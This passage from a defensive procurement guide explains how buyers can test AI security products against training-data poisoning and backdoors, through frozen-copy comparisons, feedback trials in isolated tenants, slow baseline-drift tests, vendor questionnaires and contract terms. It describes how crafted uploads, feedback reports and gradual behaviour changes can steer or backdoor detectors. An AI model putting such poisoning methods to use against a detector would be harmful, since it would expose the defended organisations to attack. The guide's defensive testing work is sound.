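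The reporting duty may be more valuable as evidence. When a vendor learns that an attacker is exploiting a vulnerability in its product, it has 24 hours to send the authorities an early warning and 72 hours to send a fuller notification. It must also inform affected users. Severe security incidents carry similar duties. If poisoning counts as exploiting a vulnerability, a vendor would have to report a case like the 2013 attack on Microsoft within a day of learning about it. Microsoft described that attack publicly seven months later. The duty doesn't cover attacks that vendors fail to notice. The reports are also confidential, so the public record may improve only slowly.

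The act covers remote processing that a product needs to work, such as the server a scanner uses to check an unknown file. But a mail filter that runs entirely in the cloud, with nothing for the customer to install, may fall outside the act and under other EU rules for service providers. Buyers should ask the vendor which parts of the service its declaration of conformity covers.

### What a process certificate is worth

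A good audit has an advantage over a product test because the auditor can inspect the vendor's internal processes. A laboratory sees only the product's verdicts, but an auditor can read the ingestion rules, pick training files at random and ask where each one came from, and check whether one employee can approve both a batch of data and the model trained on it. These checks bear directly on insider attacks and on the vendor's ability to repair a poisoned model, and their findings could not be obtained by submitting test files from outside, however many were used.

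Two competent auditors using the same standard should ask for similar documents and reach similar conclusions, and a buyer can compare vendors that hold the same certificate. Small customers benefit most from audits because they can't send their own inspectors. A vendor also has an incentive to keep its records in order when it knows an auditor will return.

The objection is that a vendor can follow a well-run process and still train on crafted data. The doctored ledger.exe would pass every procedural check because its record was complete and accurate.

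An ISO management certificate is even weaker evidence when the vendor retrains often. The certificate normally lasts three years, with a surveillance visit each year. A vendor that retrains weekly releases about 156 models in that time, and the auditor may look closely at the records of only a few. The certificate therefore supports the claim that the vendor usually follows its procedures, but not any claim about the model a customer is running today.

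For these reasons, AMTSO's draft cautions that regulatory compliance should not replace empirical testing of protection. The audit behind a certificate may still be better evidence than such testing for buyers worried about a dishonest employee or a compromised supplier, but it is weak evidence about the risk from public uploads until someone has measured what crafted files do to the detector.

An auditor could make that measurement by supervising an experiment on a sealed copy of the pipeline. The auditor would choose 200 targets without telling the staff who run the ingestion checks, have independent testers plant files for each, and count the wrong verdicts after retraining. If none of the 200 attacks succeeded and the attempts were independent, a true success rate above about 1.5% would be unlikely for that method of attack. The testers would then need time to study the failed attacks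 and try again. ETSI's recommendation to use independent testers would allow such an experiment, but no standard or law described here requires one.

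## Tests a buyer can run

A buyer can't plant files in a vendor's training data, but can observe how the delivered product behaves and which verdicts change after an update. Rhode proposes several trials for products whose models the vendor keeps secret. Most measure general quality or resistance to evasion. Two more trials come closer to testing for steering. In one, the buyer runs the same private files through every update. In the other, the buyer uses an isolated account to check whether repeated feedback or slow changes in behaviour change the product's verdicts.

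### Trials for a closed product

Rhode starts with recent files, emails or traffic that the buyer has collected on its own network and labelled. Testing the product on these samples shows whether its training data resembled what the buyer receives. It also shows how well the product detects unfamiliar attacks, which matters because a vendor can catch well-known ones with a simple list.

A detector's score can depend heavily on how new the test samples are. In *AI ATAC 1*, Bridges, Weber and colleagues (2023) ran eight commercial detectors on 100,000 files for a US Navy competition. About 1,000 of the files were new malicious programs that no vendor had seen. One signature-based product caught 65% of all the malware but only 4% of the new programs. The four machine-learning products that vendors entered caught between 28% and 46% of the new programs.

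AV-TEST, by contrast, reported in April 2022 that products caught 99.8% of new malware on average. The test conditions probably explain part of the gap. *Assembling a Cyber Range to Evaluate Artificial Intelligence / Machine Learning* (Nichols, Spakes and colleagues, 2022) reports that the Navy's rules barred products from updating or sending files out for analysis, whereas AV-TEST keeps them online. Rhode advises buyers to check that detection still works offline. Running the same samples with and without a connection shows how much of the protection depends on the vendor's servers.

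In the frozen-copy trial, the buyer installs an offline copy of the product, blocks its updates and tests it on new samples for several months. Rhode suggests this as a way to see how well a model performs as attacks change. The buyer learns more by running an updated copy beside it. The updated copy should do better on new malware, so an analyst should examine any group of related samples that the frozen copy catches and the updated copy misses. Files planted after the freeze can only have affected the updated copy, but files planted earlier may have affected both, so both could make the same mistake. The trial is impossible if the product analyzes samples on the vendor's servers, because the buyer can't block updates there.

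A buyer can test how a product handles files unlike anything in its training data by giving it meaningless ones, such as a document of random characters or a valid program header followed by random bytes. The product might report low confidence, pass the file to another component, crash, or call the file harmless without a warning. If it calls such files harmless by default, the buyer should worry, because an attacker could look for working malware that gets the same verdict.

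Rhode suggests testing evasion by altering malware that the product already detects, for instance by packing it (compressing or encrypting the program so that its bytes look different). With a network product, the buyer can slow down a flood of traffic and see whether the product still raises an alarm. *URET* (2023) altered malware to fool an open-source detector and then uploaded it to VirusTotal, where some engines caught only 6% of the altered malware.

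The buyer has to confirm that the altered malware still works, since a product may be right to ignore a broken file. The buyer can also pack some harmless programs in the same way for comparison. If the product flags those too, it is reacting to the packing rather than the malware.

For products that learn normal behaviour, the buyer can stage a simulated attack and a harmless but unusual event, such as copying a large photo archive at three in the morning. The product may flag both, but it should rank the attack higher. Otherwise it is measuring only how unusual an event is, and analysts will have to work out which alarms matter.

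Watermarked samples can reveal whether the vendor reuses customer data. The buyer puts a unique marker in data that only this product sees and later tries to recover it from the product. With a language-model assistant, the marker could be an invented project name of 16 random letters. If the assistant produces that name in a second account that should have no access to the data, the vendor has mixed data between customers.

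A malware scanner gives less direct evidence. The buyer could write several families of harmless test programs, submit half of the families to the product, and later test new members of all of them. If verdicts change only for the submitted families, the vendor has probably learned from the submissions. No change proves little, because training on a file may not visibly affect the verdicts. Rhode considers watermarking best practice but warns of its high cost.

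### Which part of the product made the decision

Like the laboratories' tests, these trials test the whole product, as Rhode cautions, including its hand-written rules and any human analysis behind it. A buyer therefore can't be sure that the learned detector caused a failure or a success.

Some products help a buyer narrow down the cause by naming the responsible component in their alarms or letting an administrator switch components off. Testing with new malware also helps, because few signatures will match it. The buyer should run each file as well as copy it to the disk. One of the signature-based products in Bridges and colleagues' experiment apparently ignored files until someone opened them, so a trial that only copied files would have recorded every one as a miss.

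### The same private files after every update

A buyer can repeat the vendor's comparison of old and new versions with a private reference set, a fixed collection of files whose correct verdicts the buyer knows. The vendor's set is probably far larger, but the buyer's can include programs the vendor's may lack, such as ledger.exe and the firm's in-house tools. If an attacker has caused the detector to block one of these programs, the test will show the false alarm.

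For the malicious part of the set, the buyer can use attacks its own staff have already investigated, since Rhode notes that such investigations provide reliable labels. Programs that are unwanted but not strictly malicious, such as adware, should have a separate label or stay out of the set. Otherwise a flip may reflect only a change in the vendor's policy on adware.

Engines often revise their verdicts without any attack, so the buyer should run the set twice on the same version and count the changes. If five of 2,000 verdicts change with no update, five changes after an update are weak evidence of an attack unless the files are related. Looking up the product's verdicts on VirusTotal cannot replace running it. According to research that Bridges and colleagues cite, engines on VirusTotal differ from the corresponding installed products in both detections and false alarms.

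Keeping the set private is difficult. A product may upload unfamiliar files to the vendor, who may then label and train on them, which would inflate later scores. The buyer can turn off sample sharing, if the product allows it, or run the set on an isolated machine. The buyer can also hold back a randomly chosen half and use it only once a year. If the product does much better on the half used regularly, the vendor has probably learned from those files.

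### Feedback and slow changes in a test tenant

With the vendor's consent, a buyer can use a spare tenant (a separate customer area on the vendor's cloud service) to test whether repeated feedback changes the product's verdicts. Suppose the buyer prepares 40 simulated phishing emails, of the kind companies use to train staff, and the product blocks them all. The buyer picks 20 at random, uses several test accounts to report them as safe, and then sends all 40 again. If six now get through and all six are among the reported emails, the reports probably had an effect, because the chance of all six falling in that group would otherwise be about 1%.

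The buyer should also send new emails that resemble the reported ones. If only exact copies get through, the product has probably added them to a list of exceptions. If the new emails get through as well, the feedback has changed something more general, which an attacker could exploit with a message nobody has reported. Repeating the trial with 1, 10 and 100 reports shows how much feedback it takes to change what the product lets through. Withdrawing the reports shows whether the buyer can undo the change.

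To test how the product handles slow changes in behaviour, the buyer can set up two servers that each upload 2 GB a day. After the product has learned this pattern, one server uploads slightly more each day, always staying below the level that triggers an alarm, while the other stays at 2 GB. After 30 days, both upload 5 GB on the same day. If the product raises an alarm only for the steady server, the gradual increase has raised the other server's baseline.

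This would happen with the simple product in the earlier example that had a learning speed of 0.1 and a fixed 1 GB alarm limit. Its baseline would have risen from 2 GB to 5 GB. The buyer also has to allow time for the initial learning, because most of the network products that Nichols and colleagues tested needed several weeks to learn what was normal.

Before either trial, the vendor must confirm that nothing from the test tenant will reach the model other customers use. Otherwise the buyer might poison a live product. With this restriction, the trials can show how the product adapts to one customer, but not how feedback affects the shared model. To measure that, the vendor would have to run the experiment on an isolated copy of its pipeline.

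### Isolation and permission

A buyer testing with live malware needs a machine with no connection to the company's network and no real passwords or documents on it. Nichols and colleagues gave their test site its own network and controlled all internet access through a single computer. They ran each file in a virtual machine, a simulated computer that testers can return to a saved state. Resetting it after every file prevents one infection from affecting the next result.

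Isolating the test machine has drawbacks. Bridges and colleagues note that many malware samples hide their behaviour when the environment seems wrong, so a file may do nothing on a disconnected machine. The product also can't use any analysis that runs on the vendor's servers. The buyer can allow connections to those servers alone, but the product may then send the test files to the vendor.

A buyer needs the vendor's written permission to run trials on its cloud service. The agreement should specify the tenant, the dates, the kinds of input, the maximum number of inputs and who can stop the trial. It should also require the vendor to delete the test data afterwards. If test messages pass through another company's mail service, that company may have to agree as well.

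The agreement should settle in advance whether the buyer may share the results. Bridges and colleagues had to keep the products in their competition anonymous, so buyers can't use the published figures to choose between vendors.

### How much a clean result proves

Suppose a product catches all 300 malicious files in a trial. If its true miss rate were p and the files were independent, the chance of seeing no misses would be (1 − p)³⁰⁰. At a miss rate of 1%, that chance is about 5%. The buyer can therefore say with 95% confidence that the miss rate is below about 1%. More generally, n trials without a miss give an upper limit of:

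p < 3/n

This is the rule of three. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommends it to surgeons who read that an operation has had no complications, provided n is more than 30. To show that a product misses fewer than one file in a thousand, a buyer would need to test 3,000 files without a miss. A single miss in 300 raises the upper limit from 1% to about 1.6%.

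The limit applies only to inputs like those in the trial. If the buyer drew 300 files at random from last month's malicious email, the result is weak evidence of how well the product detects malware altered to evade it, and even weaker evidence of whether it would catch one file that an attacker has protected by poisoning the training data. *Systematic reviews of adverse effects*, a guide for medical researchers, similarly warns that finding no harmful events does not prove a treatment harmless, and advises asking how thoroughly the researchers looked.

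Related files also provide less information than the same number of independent files. *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) examined tests of language models in which several questions concerned the same passage of text. In one test, accounting for this roughly tripled the standard error, the typical size of the chance error in a score. If variants of the same malware had a similar effect, 300 files would provide about as much information as 33 independent ones, and the upper limit on the miss rate would be about 9% instead of 1%. If the product always treats every variant of a family alike, each family counts as only one trial.

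Chance errors also make small falls in accuracy hard to see. For a product with accuracy p on n independent files, the standard error is:

SE = √(p(1 − p)/n)

If a product scores 97% accuracy on 10,000 files, the standard error is 0.17 percentage points, so the true accuracy could easily be anywhere from 96.7% to 97.3%. If poisoning lowered accuracy by 0.15 points, the product would look unchanged. That was the largest average fall in F1 that Yang and colleagues found on clean files. F1 is a different measure from accuracy, but the figure gives an idea of the scale. A buyer who tested the old and new versions on separate sets would need about 200,000 files in each to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall that small.

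Testing both versions on the same files makes the comparison more sensitive. Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend this approach for language models. The uncertainty then depends on how many verdicts change between versions. A fall of 0.15 percentage points in accuracy on 10,000 files means 15 more errors. If 20 verdicts changed from right to wrong and five from wrong to right, the standard error of the difference would be only 0.05 points, and the fall would be unlikely to be due to chance. If 60 changed for the worse and 45 for the better, the standard error would be 0.10 points, and the same fall could easily be due to chance.

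Even this comparison can miss a targeted attack that changes a single verdict, so the buyer still has to inspect the files whose verdicts changed and decide whether any of them matter.

### Why an unknown trigger stays hidden

A buyer checking for a targeted false alarm against software it owns knows which file to test. A backdoor is much harder to find, because the buyer's test files are unlikely to contain the trigger.

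A buyer can't feasibly try every possible trigger. A sequence of eight bytes has about 1.8 × 10¹⁹ possible values, and testing them all at a million files a second would take about 585,000 years. This assumes that the buyer knows how long the trigger is and where it goes in the file. Real triggers can be longer, or combine several properties of a program. A cleverer search might find some of them, but Goldwasser and colleagues proved that a dishonest trainer can build a backdoor that no efficient search through queries will find.

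A buyer can test a specific suspicion, such as an incident report's claim that a certain phrase in a program's description makes a product miss malware. The buyer makes two copies of 100 malicious files that the product normally catches, then adds the suspected phrase to one set and a meaningless phrase of the same length to the other. If the product misses many more files with the suspected phrase, the weakness is real. If the results are the same, the buyer has good evidence that the phrase isn't a trigger in those kinds of file, but not that the product has no other triggers.

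### What one firm can do and what takes a group

Some of these trials need only a spare computer, while others need malware specialists or dozens of machines.

| Organisation | Realistic trials |
|---|---|
| Small firm without security staff | Its own programs after each major update, detection in offline mode, a few harmless anomalies |
| Company with security analysts | Recent malicious samples, a full private reference set, a frozen copy, feedback in a test tenant |
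| Group of buyers or shared laboratory | Altered malware, watermarked samples, network products under realistic traffic, sets of many thousands of files |

A small firm should start with harmless files, because it can test them safely. It can copy the installers and programs it depends on to a spare computer, update the security product there before updating it elsewhere, and check that they all still open without an alarm. If 300 different programs pass, the firm can be about 95% confident, by the rule of three, that the false alarm rate for similar programs is below about 1%. It can repeat the test after major updates, or whenever the product blocks something it shouldn't. It should not handle live malware without someone who knows how to contain it.

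Computing time doesn't have to stop a company with analysts from running its own test. Nichols and colleagues' virtual machines each spent less than five minutes on a file. At five minutes per file, one machine would take about 25 hours to test 300 files and about five weeks to test 10,000. The researchers ran about 2,000 virtual machines at once on 16 large servers, so they could test a product on 100,000 files in about 16 hours. Before each full run, they tried about 1,500 representative files to catch faulty settings. A smaller buyer can run the same check with 20 or 30 files.

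Testing network products takes much more preparation. For their second competition, Nichols and colleagues built about 400 simulated machines that exchanged mail, visited websites and logged in and out. They combined this activity with real background traffic to imitate a network of more than 1,000 users. They also had to make the attacking machines look like the others, because a learned detector might otherwise detect the test equipment and appear to have detected the attack. Few companies could justify building such a test network to choose one product.

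A group of buyers could share the cost through a trade association or a university laboratory. If 20 firms each contributed 500 files, they would have a reference set of 10,000. They should remove duplicates, since 20 copies of a popular program count as only one test. The firms could also compare results after an update. If the same program suddenly triggers alarms at several firms, the cause is probably a change the vendor sent to everyone, whereas an alarm at one firm may come from its own settings or local learning.

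## Questions for the vendor and how to grade the answers

Buyers' own trials can't show which training files caused a wrong verdict, so they have to ask the vendor. The sixteen questions below concern the product's data and labels, the release of new models, and the vendor's own attack tests. Each is paired with a document or demonstration that would support the answer, because a vendor can describe good practice convincingly without following it.

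### Questions in existing guides

The UK's National Cyber Security Centre published advice on choosing intelligent security tools in 2019. According to a summary by the law firm CMS, buyers should find out whether a product keeps learning after initial training and whether the vendor pools their data with other customers'. CMS warns that another customer's data could introduce a bias or a virus, that wrong labels can be fatal to a tool, and that operators' feedback can unintentionally bias it. A buyer worried about poisoning should ask about the same things, but CMS treats them mostly as accidents and includes no question about deliberately planted data.

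In *ERCIM News*, a European research magazine, Kieseberg, Tjoa and Holzinger describe a guide to buying secure AI. They intend it only for ruling out unsuitable products early. Its questions cover control over data and models, patching, and access to source code. They also help the buyer judge whether the vendor's contact person can answer correctly. The article does not mention poisoning or retraining.

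Rhode comes closer, advising buyers to ask how a product sets its anomaly threshold and recalculates its baseline over time. Buyers should also request error rates, the types of false alarm, a diagram of what takes over when the model fails, and hashes of the malware test samples, which let them check whether those samples were already well known. For attacks on the model itself, Rhode refers readers to a separate guide.

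Zeltser has five questions for buyers of products that protect AI systems. None is about training, but the last, on what evidence supports each claimed capability, applies to any product.

The most thorough list is the *AI Consensus Assessments Initiative Questionnaire (AI-CAIQ) v1.1* (2026) from the Cloud Security Alliance, an industry non-profit. Its 320 questions are based on a catalogue of 247 controls (Bregkou, 2026, *AI Controls Matrix v1.1*). One control requires companies to prevent data poisoning and continuously look for it. Others cover the origin of data, dataset versions and rollback.

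The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Model Providers* list ten checks for the poisoning control. Auditors verify, for example, that the provider validates its data sources, looks for anomalies and has a response plan for poisoning. Two other checks cover access restrictions and encryption, which protect against intruders but not against crafted uploads. None of the ten covers how many files a tester planted or how many attacks succeeded. Separate controls call for attack simulations and tests of the defences, so a vendor that follows the whole catalogue may have these figures, but the buyer still has to ask for them.

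HITRUST, an American certification body, also includes data poisoning, model poisoning and compromised outside datasets among the threats its AI security assessment considers.

### The trouble with fluent answers

One objection to question lists like these is that they reward vendors who write well. The Cloud Security Alliance's *STAR Registry Listing for AI Hub* (2025) describes the alliance's questionnaire as a set of yes/no questions. A vendor with any check on its data sources can truthfully answer yes, even if the check stops no planted files. Vendors can also get help with their wording from State of AI's *When a Customer Sends You an AI Questionnaire*, a "response kit" for companies facing a procurement deadline.

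The Cloud Security Alliance's questionnaire, the AI‑CAIQ, has a section where vendors can justify their answers and provide evidence. A vendor that submits its self-assessment to the alliance's public registry gets a Level 1 listing, while Level 2 requires an outside audit. A buyer should therefore check a listing's level and date before relying on it. The alliance's *Filling in the AI‑CAIQ* (2025) refers to version 1.0.2 of the questionnaire, so an older listing may not reflect the current questions.

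Asking for artefacts solves much of this problem. An artefact is something the vendor's normal work produces, such as a log of rejected files or the record of a release that staff stopped. A vendor that does the work can send one quickly, but a vendor that doesn't would have to invent it, which is riskier than giving a vague answer. The buyer should choose the date or model version so that the vendor can't pick its best example. For rollback, the Cloud Security Alliance has auditors interview staff, read the procedures, and check a sample of recent or high-risk models to confirm that someone tested the rollback.

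However, asking for artefacts favours large vendors with many written procedures. Zeltser points out that a startup can release an innovative product before its documentation is complete, and advises buyers to run their own trial. A small vendor without a formal report on tracing bad data could instead trace a file while the buyer watches.

### A scale for the evidence

The following scale grades the evidence behind each claim.

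| Grade | Evidence | What it supports |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | Assertion | The vendor is willing to make the claim |
| 1 | Written policy | Staff have instructions to do something |
| 2 | Record of the policy in use | Staff did it on the occasions recorded |
| 3 | Vendor's test result | A particular attack had this effect on a particular version |
| 4 | Test by an outsider with inside access | Someone independent tried to defeat the actual defences |
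| 5 | Robustness certificate with stated limits | No attack within the limits can change the verdict |

The grade measures how well the vendor has supported a claim, not how well the product performs. A careful test in which 40% of attacks succeed is still grade 3 evidence. Evidence with a higher grade is not always more useful to a buyer. For example, a grade 5 certificate that covers two planted files may be less useful than a grade 4 test with a hundred.

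Buyers should grade only the evidence they have seen. A report the vendor mentions but won't show counts as an assertion, and so does a feature the vendor plans to add. An ISO management certificate usually earns grade 2, because the audit behind it mainly confirms that staff follow procedures. Buyers should note beside each grade the component, model version and kind of attack that the evidence covers.

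HITRUST already grades evidence in a similar way. For one requirement partly about training-data poisoning, its assessors look for a policy, written or not, and score it against a rubric. On the scale above, an unwritten policy would stay at grade 0 until the vendor showed records of staff following it.

### Sixteen questions

The quoted answers and their figures are invented. The first four questions concern what the product learns from and who can influence it.

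| Question | Why it matters | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Which outside sources feed each learned component, and what share comes from each? | An attacker can use any source that accepts files from outside | "We learn from billions of signals worldwide" | "Our file scanner gets 45% of its data from partners, 30% from public uploads, 15% from customers and 10% from analysts" | A data-flow diagram and the shares for the latest release |
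| 2. Can one customer's files or feedback change another's verdicts? | If so, an attacker may only need to buy a licence | "Your data is safe with us" | "Dismissing an alarm affects only your network, and we train on your files only if you opt in" | A demonstration with two test accounts |
| 3. How much can one source, or one group of similar files, add to the training data? | A few planted files may be enough | "Attackers supply a negligible share" | "We accept at most 20 near-duplicates of a program; this removed 41,200 files in August" | The ingestion rules and a month's rejection log |
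| 4. Whose base model do you use, and what do you know about its training? | The supplier can influence the product, and so can anyone who poisoned its data | "A leading language model" | "We use this version from this supplier, which withholds its training data, so we restrict what our assistant can do" | An AI bill of materials and the supplier's own reply |

A vendor may reasonably insist on a confidentiality agreement before it reveals exact limits.

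The next three questions concern labels.

| Question | Why it matters | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence to request |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5. Who or what assigns labels, and how often are they wrong? | Outsiders can influence engines' verdicts, and engines may copy each other | "We use an industry consensus" | "Five engines that don't share verdicts must agree; analysts rechecked 1,000 random labels in August and found 14 wrong" | The labelling rule and the results of the recheck |
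| 6. What happens when engines disagree or a label changes? | A model can keep an error that the engines have corrected | "The system corrects itself" | "We rescan public files after three weeks; 0.4% of the labels behind the current model have changed since" | Label histories for files the buyer picks |
| 7. How can a customer or software developer dispute a verdict? | Allowing one file leaves the error in the model | "Contact support" | "An analyst replies within a working day and searches the training data for similar wrong labels" | Three closed disputes, traced through to the next model |

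The random recheck in the fifth question would catch a careless labelling process but probably not a targeted attack. If an attacker planted 500 files in a training set of five million, a random sample of 1,000 labels would have about a 10% chance of including any of them.

Questions 8 to 12 are about how the vendor checks, releases and withdraws a model.

| Question | Why it matters | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence to request |
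|---|---|---|---|---|
| 8. How do you compare a new model with the current one? | Accuracy can stay level while the model starts blocking one firm's programs | "Every model must reach 99% accuracy" | "We review changed verdicts by software publisher and malware family; in August this delayed a release by two days" | The comparison for a release the buyer picks |
| 9. Do retrained models go out in stages, and what stops a release? | A process for program updates may leave out models | "We follow best practice" | "Models go through the same four stages as program updates, and a set rise in false alarms stops them" | The record of the last release that staff stopped |
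| 10. How quickly can you find and withdraw every model trained on a given file? | Customers may go on using a poisoned model in the meantime | "We have full traceability" | "In our June exercise, finding them took two hours and withdrawing them took a day" | A live search for a file the buyer names |
| 11. Who tests the product when the base model changes? | Verdicts may change although the vendor altered nothing | "Our supplier tests its models" | "We keep a fixed version until the new one passes our tests" | Results from the last change of version |
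| 12. What happens if the model fails or refuses to analyse a file? | An attacker may be able to cause the refusal | "Our service is highly reliable" | "The file goes to a sandbox; a refusal never counts as a clean verdict" | Rhode's failure diagram and a demonstration |

The last group asks what attack tests the vendor has run, who ran them, and what happened.

| Question | Why it matters | Weak answer | Strong answer | Evidence to request |
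|---|---|---|---|---|
| 13. Which poisoning attacks have you tried on a copy of your pipeline, with what access, budget and success rate? | Without these details, no result could contradict the claim | "We use adversarial training" | "Using public uploads and 100 files per target, 3 of 200 attacks succeeded" | The full report, including the successful attacks |
| 14. Who ran the tests, and did they adapt to your defences? | A fixed attack can make a defence look stronger than it is | "Our experts test continuously" | "An outside team read our filter code and spent 30 days improving its attack" | The team's report and its terms of engagement |
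| 15. Which attacks can't you stop? | A buyer can prepare for a known weakness | "None that we know of" | "We can't rule out a backdoor planted by our base model's supplier" | A dated list of unsolved threats |
| 16. Has anyone tried to poison your product, and how would you know? | A lack of known attacks may mean that nobody looked | "We have had no incidents" | "We found two campaigns since 2024, and we search every month for groups of malware that only the new model misses" | Incident reports and the latest monthly search |

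The buyer should ask how often the attack succeeds with the vendor's filters switched off. Without that rate, a report of three successes in 200 attempts is hard to interpret. If 180 of the 200 attempts succeeded without the filters, the filters made a large difference, but if only five did, the testers used a weak attack.

Few buyers will have time for all sixteen questions. A buyer with only one meeting could ask for the source shares, the comparison of two models, the live search and the poisoning test report. Vendors can realistically provide grade 2 evidence for most questions about data, labels and releases. A claim that the product resists poisoning needs at least grade 3 evidence.

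### Products built on another company's model

If a vendor can't find out what data its base model was trained on, "We don't know" is the correct answer, and it is more useful than praise for the model supplier's standards. The buyer should then ask what the vendor has done to reduce the risk.

*P.2.6 Confirm Integrity of AI model data*, in the P-SSCRM framework for managing software suppliers, has three relevant questions. A company should explain how its checks on AI models compare with its checks on other outside components, how it makes sure the models are regularly maintained, and how it tracks the origin of its models and data. The first answer may show that a vendor reviews every open-source library it uses but downloads language models without checking them.

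The Australian Signals Directorate (2025) suggests asking suppliers where they get training data and how they ensure it is unbiased and high-quality. The agency lists this question under low-quality data, which it does not class as an intentional attack, so a buyer should also ask who could have tampered with the data.

A security vendor that uses a purchased model may complete a questionnaire without answering the questions about training. Bregkou explains that the alliance provides separate guidance for model providers, application providers and other roles. The vendor may therefore answer as an application provider and leave those questions to its supplier. The buyer should ask for the supplier's answers too, or for a statement that the supplier refused to give them.

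Under the Cloud Security Alliance's guidelines, auditors check whether model providers give the companies that use their models information about attacks and hashes for checking the model files. The security vendor can request both from its supplier. The hashes are useful only if the vendor runs the model itself, because a vendor that sends its queries to the supplier's servers never receives the files and has to rely on the supplier to keep the version fixed. For the vendor's own part of the product, the alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for Application Providers* direct auditors to obtain existing assurance reports, such as SOC 2 reports on a service company's controls, and look for AI-specific risks in them.

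If nobody can establish how the base model was trained, the buyer can still limit the damage from a wrong answer. CMS advises buyers to decide whether they want a tool that informs a person's decision or one that acts by itself. An assistant that summarises quarantined emails can mislead an analyst, but one that can release them could let an attack through without human review.

### One vendor's reply, graded

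Suppose a buyer asks whether a malware scanner resists poisoning and receives this reply:

*Our detector resists data poisoning. Our rules limit anonymous uploads to 5% of the training data. In August, our filters rejected 41,200 near-duplicate files. In our own tests, only 3 of 200 poisoning attacks succeeded. An independent laboratory has confirmed these results, and our detector is certifiably robust.*

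The vendor attaches its ingestion rules, the August log, the test report, a letter from the laboratory and a technical note about the certificate. The fifth sentence contains two claims, so the buyer grades six claims in total.

| Claim | Grade | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| The detector resists poisoning | 0 | The vendor names no attacker, budget or success rate |
| Anonymous uploads stay below 5% | 1 | The rule exists, but the vendor sent no record of the actual share |
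| Filters rejected 41,200 files | 2 | The log shows the filter at work, but not how many crafted files got past it |
| Only 3 of 200 attacks succeeded | 3 | The report describes the method, but the testers used a single attack and never adapted it |
| A laboratory confirmed the results | 3 | The laboratory read the vendor's report but had no access to the pipeline, so its letter does not raise the grade |
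| The detector is certifiably robust | 0 for poisoning | The certificate covers small changes to a scanned file and takes the training data as given |

The end of the reply sounds the most convincing but has the weakest evidence. The certificate might earn grade 5 in an assessment of evasion, but it doesn't address the buyer's question. The 5% limit would also be too loose to stop an attack, even if a record supported it.

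The fourth sentence is the most informative. The vendor measured a 1.5% success rate for that attack, but if the attempts were independent, the true rate could be nearly 4% (the upper limit at 95% confidence). Averaging the six grades would hide this. The buyer could ask the vendor to give the laboratory access to a copy of the pipeline and have it adapt the attack, which would raise the most important claim to grade 4.

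### Contract terms

The vendor's answers describe the product at the time of answering. A buyer can attach them to the contract, so that a false answer is a breach and the vendor must report any change that makes an answer untrue. The table lists five further terms worth negotiating, with example periods.

| Subject | Possible term |
|---|---|
| Model changes | The vendor gives 30 days' notice of a new base model, type of data source, labelling method or use of customer feedback |
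| Delay and rollback | The customer may postpone a new model for 30 days, or return to the previous one during that time |
| Poisoning incidents | The vendor notifies customers within 72 hours of finding good reason to believe that crafted training data changed verdicts, and lists the affected versions and dates |
| Testing | The customer may test its own copy or account and publish the results 90 days after sending them to the vendor |
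| Audit | Once a year, and after any poisoning incident, an auditor may inspect training records of the auditor's choice under a confidentiality agreement |

Most customers would have no use for notice of every retraining, and requiring their approval would be worse. The Cloud Security Alliance's *Auditing Guidelines for AI Customers* call for contracts that restrict changes directly affecting a customer's environment to explicitly authorised requests. Read literally, this could stop a vendor from retraining a malware scanner on new threats until each customer had approved the update. A contract can avoid this by authorising routine retraining in advance and listing the changes that need separate notice. The alliance also expects customers to review their own settings after a major model update, so they need to know when one happens.

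Vendors can most easily offer the right to delay or roll back updates when the software runs on the customer's own machines. The alliance lists version pinning, which keeps a product on a chosen model, among the capabilities auditors should assess. A cloud service may run one model for everybody and be unable to restore an old one for a single customer. In that case, the buyer could ask for a way to switch off the learned component and rely on the product's other checks. Either way, the contract should state how long the vendor will keep older models, because the buyer can't roll back to a model that has been deleted.

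The contract's incident terms need to mention poisoning explicitly. Many contracts require notice of a security breach, but a vendor could argue that no breach occurred if an attacker uploaded crafted files through a public service. The duty to notify should also start before the vendor has complete proof, because otherwise a vendor can avoid it by not investigating.

Vendors can reasonably want some control over published tests, since a careless tester can misconfigure a product and blame it for the result. Giving the vendor 90 days to reply and fix any weakness addresses that concern. A veto over publication would go too far, because customers would then see only favourable results.

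A small firm usually has to accept the vendor's standard contract, but it can compare what different vendors offer or negotiate through a trade association whose members use the same product. An association can also get an audit more easily, because one auditor can inspect the training records once and report to all the members. If the vendor refuses all these terms, the firm can at least choose a short contract, so that it can leave when the vendor's answers change.
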